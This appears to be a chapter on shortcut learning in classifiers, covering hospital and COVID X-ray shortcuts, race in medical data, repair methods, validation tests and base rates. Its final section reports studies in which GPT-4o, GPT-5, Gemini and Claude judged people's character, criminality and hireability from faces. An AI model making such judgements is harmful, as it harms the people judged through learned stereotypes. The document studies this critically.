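*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) describes a network trained on generated pictures of a small square on a plain background. The label depended only on whether the square was dark or bright, but the brightness of the background also matched the label in 98% of the pictures, leaving 16 exceptions among the 800 used for training. The trained network classified all 800 correctly. On a test set with equal numbers of each of the four combinations of square and background brightness, its accuracy was 51.1% overall and 1.8% on the worst combination. It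 had learned to follow the background and had memorised the 16 exceptions.

A more complicated shortcut did less damage. In photographs of celebrities, Delzer and Bender made sex a shortcut for identifying blond hair, again with 98% agreement. A network has to combine many features to recognise sex. This time, accuracy in the worst group was 38.2%. The two tasks differ in other ways, but the result is consistent with simplicity bias.

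The squares also illustrate underspecification, which means that several rules fit the training data equally well. "Bright square" and "bright background, apart from these 16 pictures" both classify every training picture correctly, so the average error gives no reason to prefer either. They give different answers only on new data. The difference between BERT and RoBERTa may have a similar cause.

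Classifiers of people are especially prone to this problem. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* reports that models tend to learn a shortcut when the valid cue is noisier than the shortcut. Signs of conscientiousness in a video, if there are any, are faint and vary from person to person, while a bookshelf is easy to detect.

### Pneumonia and COVID-19

The best-known cases come from chest X-rays. For *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) collected 158,323 chest X-rays from three American sources: Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and a network of hospitals in Indiana. Of the Mount Sinai images, 34.2% were labeled as pneumonia, compared with only 1.2% of the NIH images and 1.0% of the Indiana images.

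A network trained on images from both Mount Sinai and the NIH had an AUC of 0.931 on new images from the same two places. But a rule that used only the hospital an image came from had an AUC of 0.861. About 91% of the pneumonia images came from Mount Sinai and about 80% of the others came from the NIH, so the hospital alone was usually enough to rank an image with pneumonia above one without it. This information is useless within a single hospital, where the network's AUC was 0.805 (Mount Sinai) and 0.733 (NIH). On images from Indiana, it was 0.815.

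The network could easily have used information about which hospital an X-ray came from. When Zech and colleagues trained another network to identify the hospital, it was right for more than 99.9% of the images from both places. One clue was the marker that technicians put on an X-ray to show left and right.

Zech and colleagues then tested whether the difference in pneumonia rates was the cause. They drew groups of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, with the same overall rate of pneumonia. When both hospitals had a rate of 5%, the network did about as well on images from Indiana as on new images from those two hospitals. When one hospital's rate was roughly ten times the other's, the network did better on new images from the two hospitals, but the improvement didn't carry over to Indiana. This is strong evidence that the difference in rates was the cause, because the hospitals, machines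 and labelling methods were the same throughout.

A COVID-19 detector provides an even more extreme example. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) rebuilt the kind of detector that several teams had recently announced. All the images with COVID-19 came from one collection of 408 X-rays, gathered mostly from scientific articles and websites, and all the images without it came from the NIH. Every difference between the two sources matched the label perfectly, as it did when Wu and Zhang took criminals' pictures from the police and everyone else's from the web.

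The detectors lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from other hospitals. To find out what the detectors relied on, DeGrave and colleagues swapped the left-right markers between images with and without COVID-19. This changed the predictions significantly more than swapping random patches of the same size. Moving the patient's shoulders to the top edge of the image also raised the predicted odds of COVID-19. Simpler networks did no better, so the size of the model wasn't the cause.

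DeGrave and colleagues then tried better data, with both kinds of image from the region around Valencia, Spain. They expected fewer shortcuts, but performance again dropped sharply on images from elsewhere. The detectors probably learned something about the disease, since the researchers found that networks could detect real changes in the lungs. They estimated that this accounted for only a minority of the performance. Ben Ahmed, Goldgof and colleagues (2021), in *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks*, also found high accuracy on images from sources the models had seen and poor accuracy on the rest.

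These networks are old, but the problem persists. *The Case for Local AI Development* (2026) gives the same warning about imported software that screens the X-rays of former miners in southern Africa for tuberculosis and silicosis.

### Race in medical data

A shortcut may also be a fact about the patient. *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues, 2022) showed that networks can identify patients' race from scans. This surprised many people, because race is a social category with no obvious counterpart in an X-ray.

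It is still unclear how the networks predict demographics from medical images. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* tested such predictions on ultrasound videos of the heart. Predictions of age and sex also worked at other institutions, as expected, because hearts change with age and differ between the sexes. Predictions of race were less accurate and did not work as well at other institutions. They seemed to depend on other characteristics that happened to differ between the racial groups in the data.

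A model can infer a person's race even when race isn't one of its inputs. Velichkovska, Gjoreski and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in vital signs?*, found that models can do this from the values of vital signs alone. If a disease label is more common in one racial group in the training data, for whatever reason, a model can use race to predict the label.

A model may be able to recover race from an image without using it to diagnose. In 2025, *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* examined a leading general-purpose model for chest X-rays on five public datasets. The model missed disease more often in women, younger patients and Black patients, and the gaps were larger than among radiologists. It also encoded far more information about race than radiologists could read from the images. These findings are consistent with the model using race to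 diagnose, but faulty labels could produce the same gaps.

Software meant to detect shortcuts automatically needs testing too. In *SHORTKIT-ML*, Cajas, Marzullo and colleagues (2026) used 13 detection methods to look for traces of sex, age and race in seven networks that process X-rays. Three of the methods flagged a shortcut every time on artificial data that contained none. Of the other ten, between three and five detected traces of sex, and three or four detected traces of race.

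### Balancing the data

The most direct fix is to collect data in which the shortcut does not predict the label. The invented firm could photograph each person in the same room. If the data already exist, a team can record the shortcut attribute for each example, group the examples by label and attribute, and keep the same number from each group.

Balancing the data requires knowing what the shortcut is, and it can discard most of the examples. The firm has only ten exceptions with each label, so a balanced set would contain ten photographs from each of the four groups, or 40 of its 200. A balanced set drawn from the COVID-19 collections would contain nothing, because two of the four groups are empty.

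Small samples also bring new coincidences. Delzer and Bender drew a sample of tissue images to study one shortcut. A few of the images had a black bar across them, and all of these happened to show healthy tissue.

Sometimes a team can remove the cue, as Arjovsky and colleagues did by making the digits grey. This is simple and works well, but only for a cue that someone can identify and separate from the evidence. A patient's posture, for example, is harder to remove from an X-ray.

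Reweighting keeps all the data but counts the exceptions more heavily. Among the 400 coloured training images, colour matches the label in 340 and contradicts it in 60. If each of the 60 counts 5.67 times (340/60), the two groups have equal total weight. With these weights, colour predicts the label correctly half the time and shape still does 75% of the time, so the rule with the lowest weighted error follows shape.

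The calculation assumes that the network has to find a general rule. A large network can instead memorise a few exceptions, as it did with the 16 squares, which leaves almost no error for reweighting to multiply. Reweighting also requires knowing which examples are exceptions. Some methods pick out likely exceptions by training a model once, then give extra weight to whatever it got wrong. *ShortcutProbe* (2025) instead searches the trained model for features that lead it to give the same answer to examples of different classes. The paper does without group labels on the grounds that they require a great deal of expert work and still miss subtle shortcuts, such as a few particular pixels.

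### Minimising the worst group's error

Another approach replaces the average with the error of whichever group does worst:

L_worst = max over g of E[ℓ(f(x), y) | g]

For the coloured digits, the colour rule is wrong for every image whose colour contradicts its label, so its worst-group error is 100%. The shape rule has an error of 25% in all four groups, so minimising the worst-group error selects the shape rule. In practice, the computer measures each group's error during training and counts errors more heavily in groups where the error is high. It also has to keep the network from memorising the training images, usually by penalising large weights and stopping early.

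The result depends on how the training examples are grouped. Suppose the team knows which of the two training batches each digit came from but hasn't recorded its colour. The colour rule has an error of 20% in one batch and 10% in the other, while the shape rule has 25% in both, so minimising the worse of the two batch errors would select colour again. Arjovsky and colleagues prove more generally that minimising the worst error across batches amounts to minimising some weighted average of their errors. Under any weighting of these two batches, colour is at least 80% reliable, compared with 75% for shape.

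A team may also overlook a group. In *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance*, Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues (2026) prove that there is always at least one group, though not necessarily every group, whose omission causes trouble. When that group is left out, either ordinary training would have protected the remaining groups just as well, or the method can leave the omitted group worse off than ordinary training would.

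### Rules that are stable across environments

Arjovsky and colleagues proposed a repair that doesn't require anyone to identify the shortcut. It uses data from several environments, such as hospitals, countries or years, in which the shortcut varies in strength. In the coloured digits example, the environments are the two training batches. Colour predicts the label correctly 80% of the time in one batch and 90% in the other, while shape does so 75% of the time in both.

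The method looks for a score that is equally well adjusted everywhere. A classifier usually expresses its confidence as log-odds, the logarithm of the odds that its answer is right. For shape the correct value is ln(0.75/0.25) = 1.10 in both environments. For colour it is ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39 in one and ln(0.9/0.1) = 2.20 in the other, so no single value suits both. The training objective includes a penalty for this mismatch:

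Σₑ [ Rₑ(f) + λ · (dRₑ(w·f)/dw at w = 1)² ]

Here Rₑ is the average error in environment e, and w multiplies all the scores. If making the scores larger or smaller would reduce the error in some environment, the derivative is not zero and the penalty applies. λ sets the penalty's weight. The formula must also include the ordinary error, because a classifier that always answered "50%" would incur no penalty but would be useless.

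With this objective, the network scored 70.8% in training and 66.9% in testing. The test score is far above the 17.1% from ordinary training but below the 73.0% from the greyscale network.

Later results were less encouraging. *Robust Classification under Class-Dependent Domain Shift* (2020) tried the method on another set of coloured digits, divided into environments in two ways, and found that it never did better than ordinary training. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) ran variants of the original experiment and found that the practical version of the method failed most clearly when colour was the stable cue and shape was not. Arjovsky and colleagues proved a guarantee for simple linear models, but it requires more environments as the model grows, and they could not prove one for neural networks. The method also cannot correct for a shortcut that is equally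 strong in every environment.

Developers routinely shuffle examples from different sources before dividing them into training and test sets. This destroys the information about which patterns hold across sources, so a team should record where each example came from, whatever training method it uses.

### Retraining the last layer

A neural network's earlier layers turn an image into a list of features, and the last layer weighs those features to reach an answer. Last-layer retraining assumes that the network has learned the valid features but gives them too little weight. Developers train the network as usual, assemble a small set with equal numbers of examples from each group, and then adjust only the last layer on that set.

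This takes little time or computation, and it has worked well where there were hundreds of exceptions. Only the small set needs group labels, and its images should preferably be ones the network hasn't seen. Ravuru and Srivastava created such labels automatically for text. A language model proposed surface patterns, such as a certain word, and wrote them as short programs that sorted the examples into groups. On a collection of online comments, retraining with these groups gave 70.1% accuracy in the worst group, the same as with labels made by people. Patterns in images are harder to express as programs.

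### How the repairs compare

Delzer and Bender compared several repairs under hard but realistic conditions. Most tasks had 800 training images, with as few as eight in the smallest group. The table gives accuracy on new images, averaged across the four groups, for six of their nine tests. Last-layer retraining and the worst-group method received the true group labels.

| Task and shortcut | No repair | Last layer | Worst group | Altered images |
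|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bright squares, background | 51.1% | 52.1% | 61.3% | 94.5% |
| Smiles, watermark | 51.3% | 57.5% | 56.3% | 79.6% |
| Blond hair, sex | 72.7% | 73.1% | 73.0% | 79.1% |
| Cancer in tissue, hospital's colour tint (both classes skewed) | 55.3% | 63.2% | 72.6% | 78.7% |
| Cancer in tissue, hospital's colour tint (one class skewed) | 75.4% | 81.8% | 81.0% | 75.4% |
| Maturity of ovarian follicles, size | 72.5% | 82.7% | 79.2% | 83.9% |

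Last-layer retraining hardly helped with the squares because the network already classified all 32 images in the balanced set correctly. It did much better with the follicles, where it had 93 images per group. The comparison is somewhat unfair to this method, since Delzer and Bender took the balanced set from the training data instead of holding back new images.

The last column shows results for a newer method. A program alters each image just enough to change the network's answer, and an expert decides whether the altered image really belongs to the other class. If only the watermark has changed, for example, the image goes into the training set with its original label. The results are impressive, but Bender is one of the method's inventors, and a network trained on balanced data made the decisions in place of a human expert. In the fifth test the method didn't improve the average, and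 accuracy in the worst group fell from 42.1% to 36.2%.

In practice, teams rarely have true group labels, so Delzer and Bender tried to recover them by clustering maps of the image areas that had influenced each prediction. This worked for the squares but failed completely for blond hair. For smiles, only 20% of the images assigned to one small group belonged there. With recovered labels, the worst-group method's result for the follicles dropped from 79.2% to 73.5%, barely better than with no repair.

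Choosing the settings was also a problem, because the images set aside for it included only two from each of the smallest groups. Measured accuracy in each of these groups could only be 0%, 50% or 100%, so a team with so few images can't tell whether a repair worked or the result was luck.

Repairing a model sometimes makes it less accurate than ordinary training would. Gourabathina and colleagues tested many repairs, without group labels, on an international registry of heart patients. Ordinary training reached 93.3% accuracy in the worst-scoring group, while the method that seeks stable rules reached 89.9%. Two methods that give more weight to examples the first model handled badly also fell well below ordinary training. The researchers' own method beat ordinary training by 0.9 percentage points on the heart registry and by 6.1 points on intensive care records. Any team that applies a repair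 should compare the result with the unrepaired model.

### Where every repair stops

All of these methods help a classifier predict the label from features that have a more stable relationship to it, but none of them checks whether the label is correct. Suppose someone had labelled every 7 in both batches of coloured digits as a low number. The mistake would depend on shape and be the same in both environments. Balancing the colours would not remove it, and even a network that ignored colour completely would learn it.

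The cost label in the American hospital algorithm has the same kind of fault. If Black patients receive less care than equally ill white patients in every data source, the link between patients' records and their future costs can be stable across those sources. A method that favors stable links would not filter it out.

A repair can't add information to the input either. If faces carry no sign of criminality, and a team removed every difference in camera, clothing and expression from photographs of convicted and law-abiding people, the best possible classifier would give everyone the base rate. The method that uses altered images would not work at all, because it needs an expert who can tell whether a changed face still belongs to an honest person.

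Shared prejudice is the hardest case. Arjovsky and colleagues point out that when people label images by looking at them, the link between image and label is often stable across environments. This helps if the raters are identifying cows. But if they are judging who looks trustworthy, and raters everywhere hold the same stereotype, a search for stable rules will find the stereotype.

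## Testing a trained classifier beyond its accuracy score

After training a classifier, with or without repairs such as reweighting, a team usually reports the classifier's score on held-out examples. These examples come from the same collection as the training data and share all its faults, so the test can't detect a shortcut, as *When Benchmarks Mislead* (2026) notes in a study of fake-news and sarcasm detectors. Verma (2026), in *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?*, represents a news article as two parts, the publisher's style and the content that bears on whether the article is true. If the true and false articles came from different publishers, a classifier can succeed on both the training and held-out articles by learning the publishers' styles.

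A careless split between training and test data can inflate a classifier's accuracy. Wadduwage, Jayakody and Zimianitis (2026) observe in *Beyond Perfect Scores* that medical collections often contain thousands of images from only a few dozen patients. If one patient's images fall on both sides of the split, a program can succeed by recognising the patient. They cite a study of three-dimensional scans in which dividing the data by image instead of by patient or scan inflated accuracy by up to 30%. Exact copies also inflate accuracy. In the news collection that Verma examined, 19.4% of the test articles also appeared word for word in the training set. A reviewer should therefore first ask whether the developers kept each person's data on one side of the split.

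Six further tests can distinguish a sound classifier from one that relies on a shortcut or is useless in practice. It makes sense to start with the comparisons that take little effort and can end a review early, and to leave the base-rate calculation until there is an AUC worth using.

### Trivial rules and background-only models

A useful classifier must at least outscore a program that gives everyone the most common label. In *All I Hear is Noise?*, Jouaiti and Ma (2026) trained classifiers on five collections of clinical speech, including interviews with 275 people, of whom 66 had depression. With one set of acoustic measures, the depression classifier had a weighted F1 score (the average of the F1 scores for the two labels, weighted by how common each label is) of 0.66 on full recordings and 0.67 on the silent parts alone. A program that labelled everyone "not depressed" would also score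 about 0.66 if the test group had the same mix of people. The two scores are therefore weak evidence that the classifier had learned anything, including a shortcut based on the silent parts.

The next step is to compare the classifier with a model that receives only the background or the metadata. In *Clever Hans Effect Found in Automatic Detection of Alzheimer's Disease through Speech*, Liu, Feng and colleagues (2024) used the Pitt corpus, the largest public collection of recordings for this kind of detection, in which people describe a picture aloud. A network identified Alzheimer's disease with 97.2% accuracy from the original recordings and 98.9% from the silent parts alone. The researchers had joined the silences together so that the network couldn't use pause length, which might itself be a symptom.

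They then filtered out steady background noise and evened out the volume. Accuracy fell to 63.1% on silence and 82% on full recordings. The same processing hardly changed accuracy on full recordings in a Mandarin collection (81% before, 80.7% after), so it probably hadn't destroyed useful speech. The 18.9-point gap between full recordings and silence is a much better guide to what the speech contributes than the original 97.2%.

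Removing an obvious giveaway from the data may leave others in place. Verma trained a fake-news classifier on only each article's topic field, and it had a perfect F1 score because the real and fake articles shared no topic labels. Removing that field, the news agency's name and the duplicates lowered the ordinary text classifier's F1 score only from 0.9935 to 0.9814. Also deleting the 1,000 most influential words lowered it only to 0.926. All the real articles came from a single agency, whose style is present throughout the text.

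The background cues a classifier relies on can also come from another person. *When Consistency Becomes Bias* (Watawana, Burdisso and colleagues, 2026) compares depression detectors trained on the interviewer's questions with detectors trained on the participant's answers. In an Italian collection, a language model scored 0.98 with the questions alone and 0.79 with the answers alone. On the official test set of an American collection, the scores were 0.53 with the questions and 0.68 with the answers. Another kind of model relied heavily on a few questions in the American interviews, including whether the person still went to therapy. Interviewers choose some questions in response to earlier answers, so the questions can reveal what the participant has said.

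A high score from the background alone shows that the collection contains a shortcut, but not that a classifier given the whole image uses it. A low score is evidence against shortcuts only in the background that was tested. In *Mask of Truth*, researchers hid different regions of medical images and found strong evidence of shortcuts in chest X-rays but none in glaucoma detection. They warn that a network can focus on the right part of the eye and still use the wrong feature.

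Small collections require more caution. Jouaiti and Ma report scores of 0.90 on silence and 0.82 on full recordings for dysarthria, a disorder of the muscles used in speech. But the collection they used has only 15 speakers, and about three were in the test, so one unusual speaker could account for the difference.

### External tests

The next step is to test the classifier on data from outside its original collection. Verma took three fake-news classifiers that had scored above 0.98 on their own collection and ran them on short political claims labelled by fact-checkers. Their AUCs were between 0.54 and 0.57, and none was right more often than a rule that always chose the more common label. Part of the drop may be because short claims differ from full articles, but the classifiers had clearly not learned a general way to recognise falsehood.

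Test data should differ from the training data in whatever the classifier might be using as a shortcut. When Verma tested on later articles from the same collection, the scores barely changed, as one would expect if the classifiers relied on publishers' styles. On new topics, average precision, which summarises precision across all possible thresholds, fell by 5.2 points for a simple word-counting model and 12.9 points for a language model. The language model had scored higher on the original collection, so the original scores gave no indication of its larger drop.

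A classifier's score can drop in an external test because the base rate has changed, even if the classifier used no shortcut. On the new topics, the simple model's F1 score fell from 0.99 to 0.81, but the share of fake articles had also changed. When Verma resampled the test set to restore the original share, the score was 0.94. Most of the fall therefore came from the different base rate and a threshold that no longer suited it. A reviewer should compare AUCs, or match the base rates, before attributing a drop to the association itself.

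The University of Cologne describes a study of models that predicted how people with schizophrenia would respond to antipsychotic drugs. The models were highly accurate within the clinical trial used to develop them, but no better than chance in other trials. Combining data from several trials did not help.

Success elsewhere doesn't prove validity either, because the new collection may have the same fault, as other hospitals' cost records might.

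### Negative controls

A negative control repeats the analysis for a trait that the input cannot plausibly reveal. If the classifier succeeds anyway, the method can produce good scores without any real connection between the input and the trait.

In the best-known example, from 2024, Dartmouth researchers used more than 25,000 knee X-rays (Medical Economics, 2024) to train networks to predict whether patients avoided beer or refried beans. Dartmouth Health's *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer—they don’t* reports that the networks were surprisingly accurate, although these predictions have no medical basis.

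The researchers point to differences between clinics and X-ray machines. Suppose two hospitals treat the same number of patients, and 70% of patients at one drink beer but only 30% at the other. A network that recognises the hospital can then classify 70% of all the patients correctly without detecting any effect of beer on the knee. The networks could also learn to predict the year an X-ray was taken. Attempts to remove such cues had little success because the networks then used others they had previously ignored.

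Beer drinking is an imperfect control because sex or body weight may show in a knee X-ray and also be related to drinking, so using several controls is wise. A random number would be a worse control because it has no link to the hospital. According to *Phantom Evidence* (2026), a control should match everything that could produce the result except the trait itself. It should also go through the whole analysis. If a team tried 20 networks and reported the best, it has to do the same for the control.

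The control's score then replaces guessing as the baseline. Suppose a program picks which of two people has a trait and is right 90% of the time. If it could only guess without a real signal, a correct answer would be 1.8 times as likely with the signal as without it (0.9/0.5). But if the same method is right 80% of the time about an implausible trait, the ratio is only about 1.1 (0.9/0.8).

As another control, Wadduwage and colleagues shuffle the labels between patients, keeping each patient's images together, and train and test a new model after every shuffle. The p-value is the share of shuffles that score at least as well as the true labels. If many do, the original score may reflect recognition of individual patients. With only six patients, three for each label, there are 20 ways to assign the labels, so even a perfect classifier can't have a p-value below 0.05.

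This test would not detect the blue wall, for the same reason that Wu and Zhang could not rule out a difference between their photo sources by shuffling the labels.

### Changing one attribute

A reviewer can test whether a trained classifier uses a particular cue by changing that cue in some inputs, leaving everything else the same, and comparing the outputs. Scoring the same person twice beforehand shows how much the output varies when nothing has changed.

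For text, a language model can make the edits. When Ravuru and Srivastava tested BERT and RoBERTa this way, a second model confirmed that the meaning was the same, and a short program checked that the suspect phrase was gone. Their classifiers of positive and negative opinions used none of the suspected cues, and repairs aimed at those cues didn't help. The method can therefore rule out a particular suspicion about a classifier as well as confirm one.

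Images are harder to edit cleanly. *RoentMod* presents a program that alters chest X-rays to expose a classifier's shortcuts, which can include medical devices such as pacemakers and tubes. The classifier may react to traces of the editing instead of the intended change, so a reviewer should also make an irrelevant edit of similar size. DeGrave and colleagues made such edits by swapping random patches as well as the left-right markers.

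Changing a cue in the recordings can show whether a classifier relies on it, but only if the classifier isn't retrained in between. Jouaiti and Ma found that their dysarthria classifier relied most on loudness, which can depend on where the microphone stood. When they retrained it on recordings with the loudness evened out, it still reached an F1 score of 0.83, but relied on other features. A stable score after retraining therefore doesn't show that the original classifier ignored the cue. The test also covers only cues that someone has thought to change.

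### Coston's test of discriminant validity

*Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (Coston, 2026) offers a statistical test of whether a score mainly predicts something other than what it should. A permissible proxy is a recorded outcome that reasonably stands in for what the score is meant to predict, such as law-school grades for success as a student. An impermissible proxy is something the score should not predict, for ethical or practical reasons, such as race, or anxiety when the tool is supposed to detect depression.

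The test compares losses, which are larger when a prediction is further from what happened. Loss discriminance holds if the expected loss for the impermissible proxy, Ỹ, is greater than the loss for every permissible proxy Yⱼ:

E[L(Ỹ)] > E[L(Yⱼ)] for all j

The score has to predict every permissible outcome better than it predicts the impermissible one. When there are several permissible proxies, the test has four steps.

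1. Convert the score into a probability for each outcome, using P(y = 1) = 1/(1 + exp(A × score + B)). This calibration step, known as Platt scaling, fits A and B separately for each outcome on data set aside for the purpose.
2. Calculate each person's loss for each outcome, for example as minus the logarithm of the probability given to what actually happened.
3. Rank the losses within each person and average the rank of the impermissible proxy across people.
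4. Shuffle the losses within each person many times. The classifier passes if the impermissible proxy's real average rank is higher than nearly all the shuffled ones.

The test assumes that the classifier lacks discriminant validity, and passing it is evidence against that assumption. Failing is inconclusive because the sample may be too small.

Coston tried this test on a model that used admission-test scores and college grades to predict whether law students would have above-median first-year grades. The permissible proxies were first-year grades, final grades and passing the bar exam. The test established discriminant validity with respect to gender, which was the worst-predicted outcome for 45.7% of people and the best-predicted for 2.4%. It did not establish it with respect to race, recorded as white or non-white, which was the best-predicted outcome for 91%. A version trained to hide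 race also failed, although its predictions' correlation with race was only 0.10, compared with 0.39 for the original.

Without calibration, the original model would have passed the test for race, because its predictions centred on 50% while 93% of the people in the data were white. Coston argues that calibration makes the losses comparable, but that is only partly true. If a useless score gives everyone a 93% chance of being white, its average logarithmic loss is 0.25. If it gives everyone a 50% chance of above-median grades, its loss is 0.69. The useless score therefore seems to predict race better than grades.

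The same problem probably explains a result for family income. About 8% of applicants were in the highest income category, and the model could barely identify them, with an AUC of 0.54 compared with 0.65 for final grades. Yet after calibration, its loss was lower for income than for grades in 92% of cases, which is also the share of applicants outside that category. The conclusion about race has better support because the model's AUC was 0.89 for race and 0.63 for first-year grades, and AUC doesn't depend on the base rate. A reviewer who uses the test should also check how much lower each loss is with the score than with the base rate alone.

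Coston also applied the test to COMPAS scores, with re-arrest within two years as the permissible proxy and being under 25 and race as impermissible ones. The concern about age was that the score might measure little besides youth, not that COMPAS might use age at all. The test could not establish discriminant validity for age. It narrowly failed to do so for race, with a p-value of 0.0255 against a limit of 0.025, which allowed for testing two hypotheses. Base rates may again have affected the result for age, since even in the highest-scoring quarter of defendants, only 31% were under 25.

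Coston acknowledges that the test takes the permissible proxy as given, so COMPAS could have passed even though re-arrest is a poor measure of crime. Coston also notes that the criminal justice data have the selective labels problem, because they leave out defendants whom judges kept in jail.

### Applying the base rate

A real signal may still be too weak for decisions about individuals. Suppose 5% of people have a trait and a classifier has an AUC of 0.81, the figure that Wang and Kosinski reported for predicting men's sexual orientation. Assume that the scores of people with and without the trait follow bell curves of equal spread, whose averages are *d* standard deviations apart. Then

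AUC = Φ(d/√2)

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. An AUC of 0.81 gives *d* = 1.24. A threshold halfway between the two averages is 0.62 standard deviations from each, so the classifier catches Φ(0.62), or about 73%, of people with the trait and wrongly flags about 27% of the rest. Among 10,000 people, the results would be:

| | Has the trait | Does not have it | Total |
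|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 366 | 2,540 | 2,906 |
| Not flagged | 134 | 6,960 | 7,094 |
| Total | 500 | 9,500 | 10,000 |

Of the 2,906 people the classifier flags, 366 have the trait, so its precision is about 13% and roughly seven in eight flags are wrong. If the vendor's test set contained equal numbers of people with and without the trait, the same classifier at the same threshold would have a precision of 73% on that set. The classifier labels about 73% of the 10,000 people correctly, but flagging nobody would be correct for about 95%.

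Raising the threshold reduces false alarms, but the classifier then misses more people who have the trait. At a threshold where it wrongly flags only 1% of people without the trait, it flags about 70 people correctly and 95 wrongly. Precision rises to 42%, but the classifier misses about 430 of the 500 people it is meant to find.

### What a pass does not prove

A classifier can pass all six tests and still predict re-arrest instead of crime. One way to look for this fault is to compare the score with another measure of the same construct, which is a check of convergent validity. But Coston and colleagues warn that the second measure may share the first one's weakness. Arrest records and police reports, for instance, both miss unreported crimes.

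A passing result applies only to the version, population and conditions tested. If the vendor retrains the classifier or a buyer uses it on a different group of people, the tests need repeating. A passing result also doesn't show that using the classifier leads to better decisions.

### When a vendor withholds the data

Buyers often have access only to a product's scores. They can still do much of the testing with their own cases, if the contract and privacy law allow it.

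| Test | What a buyer can do alone | What to request from the vendor |
|---|---|---|
| Trivial rule and background | Submit silent recordings or empty rooms | The share of each label in the test set, and a background-only result |
| External test | Score people whose outcomes are already known | The source of every training collection |
| Negative control | Check whether scores depend on the office or the day | A model retrained on an implausible trait |
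| One changed attribute | Edit the buyer's own files | A list of the ways the software alters files before scoring |
| Discriminant validity | Compare scores with outcomes and with the impermissible proxy | The same comparison on a larger sample |
| Base rate | Estimate how common the trait is among its own applicants | The AUC and the error rates at the proposed threshold |

Some vendors may share the lists of numbers that a network produces from each image, even if they won't release the images or the network. The shortcut detectors that Cajas and colleagues compared need only these lists, the labels and the attribute in question. On artificial data without a shortcut, requiring at least seven of the 12 detectors to flag one produced no false alarms. But only five detectors flagged a weak shortcut, so this rule would have missed it.

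If the data are confidential, an independent auditor can run the remaining tests and publish only the results. The buyer should choose the tests and the passing scores before seeing any results, so that the vendor can't report only the favourable ones. If the vendor also refuses this audit, the buyer should disregard the vendor's accuracy figure and should not use the classifier to make decisions about people unless the buyer's own tests provide enough evidence.

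## Using general-purpose AI models to classify people

An employer who can't get proper test results from a vendor may instead use a general-purpose AI model, such as those behind ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. These models will rank applications or assess a person in a photograph for anyone who asks. The user doesn't choose a label or train anything, so it isn't obvious where to look for a fault. But if the request contains no valid evidence, the model bases its answer on associations it learned in training.

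### How the associations get in

A language model learns by predicting the next word in an enormous amount of text, much of it from the web. A vision-language model also learns from pictures. In this material, people often describe strangers by their looks or mock the way others speak. *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of "Mock Ebonics", a parody of African American English. A model that predicts such parodies well has learned to connect the dialect with the insults that accompany it.

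Developers filter the text before training, which can also distort it. *Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026) cites research finding that automatic quality and toxicity filters remove a disproportionate amount of African American English. This dialect makes up as little as 0.007% to 0.18% of the documents in major collections.

Preference training comes next. People compare pairs of answers, a second program called a reward model learns to predict which answer they prefer, and developers adjust the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. This discourages openly racist statements, because raters can see them. It is much less likely to stop a model from suggesting "cook" for one writer and "professor" for another, since neither answer looks wrong by itself. Reward models can also add bias. Haq and Saldías cite a study in which reward models often gave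 higher scores to text in white mainstream English than to text in African American English.

The last source of unsound assumptions is the prompt. A user who asks "Which of these two people is more competent?" assumes that a photograph can answer the question. A user who asks for the "best fit" without defining "best" leaves the definition to the model, whereas the makers of a purpose-built classifier at least have to choose a definition when they pick a label.

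### Judging computer-generated faces

*Like humans, language models demonstrate face-to-character biases* (Lehr, Lothe and Banaji, 2026) is the most thorough test of such judgements from faces, with 13 experiments and nearly 8,000 trials. The human faces came from earlier psychological research, in which people rated many faces and researchers worked out which features made a face look competent or trustworthy. A computer then strengthened or weakened those features in a set of base faces. In most trials, a model saw two versions of the same face and had to pick one.

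The people in these pictures don't exist, so no answer is correct. The percentages show how often a model's choice matched people's first impressions, and random guessing would match 50% of the time.

GPT-4o picked the competent-looking face in 87.83% of 600 trials. The rate was 98% when the two versions of the face differed most and 70% when they were most alike. The model picked the trustworthy-looking face in 72.67% of trials. It also applied these impressions to related traits, matching human impressions in about 75% of trials on traits such as "smart" and "lazy", and in about 73% on traits such as "sincere" and "selfish".

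Lehr and colleagues then asked GPT-4o which of two people was more likely to be a serial killer, be arrested for human trafficking or run a Ponzi scheme. It picked the less trustworthy-looking face in 68.70% of 540 trials, and in 91.11% of the trials where the faces differed most in apparent trustworthiness. The researchers had first tried a larger set of questions and dropped the ones GPT-4o wouldn't answer. The result therefore shows that GPT-4o's safeguards don't block some very serious accusations, but not how readily it answers questions about crime in general.

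Another experiment used photographs of ten rhesus macaques, five of which people had rated as nice-looking and five as mean-looking. GPT-4o chose a nice-looking monkey as the more trustworthy in 66% of 150 trials. The training data is unlikely to contain ratings of these monkeys' trustworthiness, so the result suggests the model had learned a general link between features and character instead of memorising ratings. With only ten monkeys, though, one or two unusual pictures could have changed the figure substantially.

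The remaining experiments covered newer models and practical decisions: whom to hire as a university president, whose technology company to invest in, and who should manage a retirement portfolio.

| Model | Competence, all pairs | Decisions, all pairs | Decisions, most similar pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.83% | 75.19% | 48.33% |
| GPT-5 | 94.33% | 97.04% | 91.11% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 95.67% | 87.04% | 76.67% |
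| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 89.00% | 89.41% | 69.49% |

All three newer models favoured the competent-looking face in these decisions more often than GPT-4o did. A better ability to tell faces apart can't fully explain this, because GPT-4o could already distinguish the most similar faces. It picked the competent-looking one 70% of the time when asked about competence, but no more often than chance when asked whom to hire or fund. GPT-5 favoured the competent-looking face in both cases. The study doesn't cover the newer models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have since released, and its results give no reason to assume that they do better.

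### What forced choice does to the result

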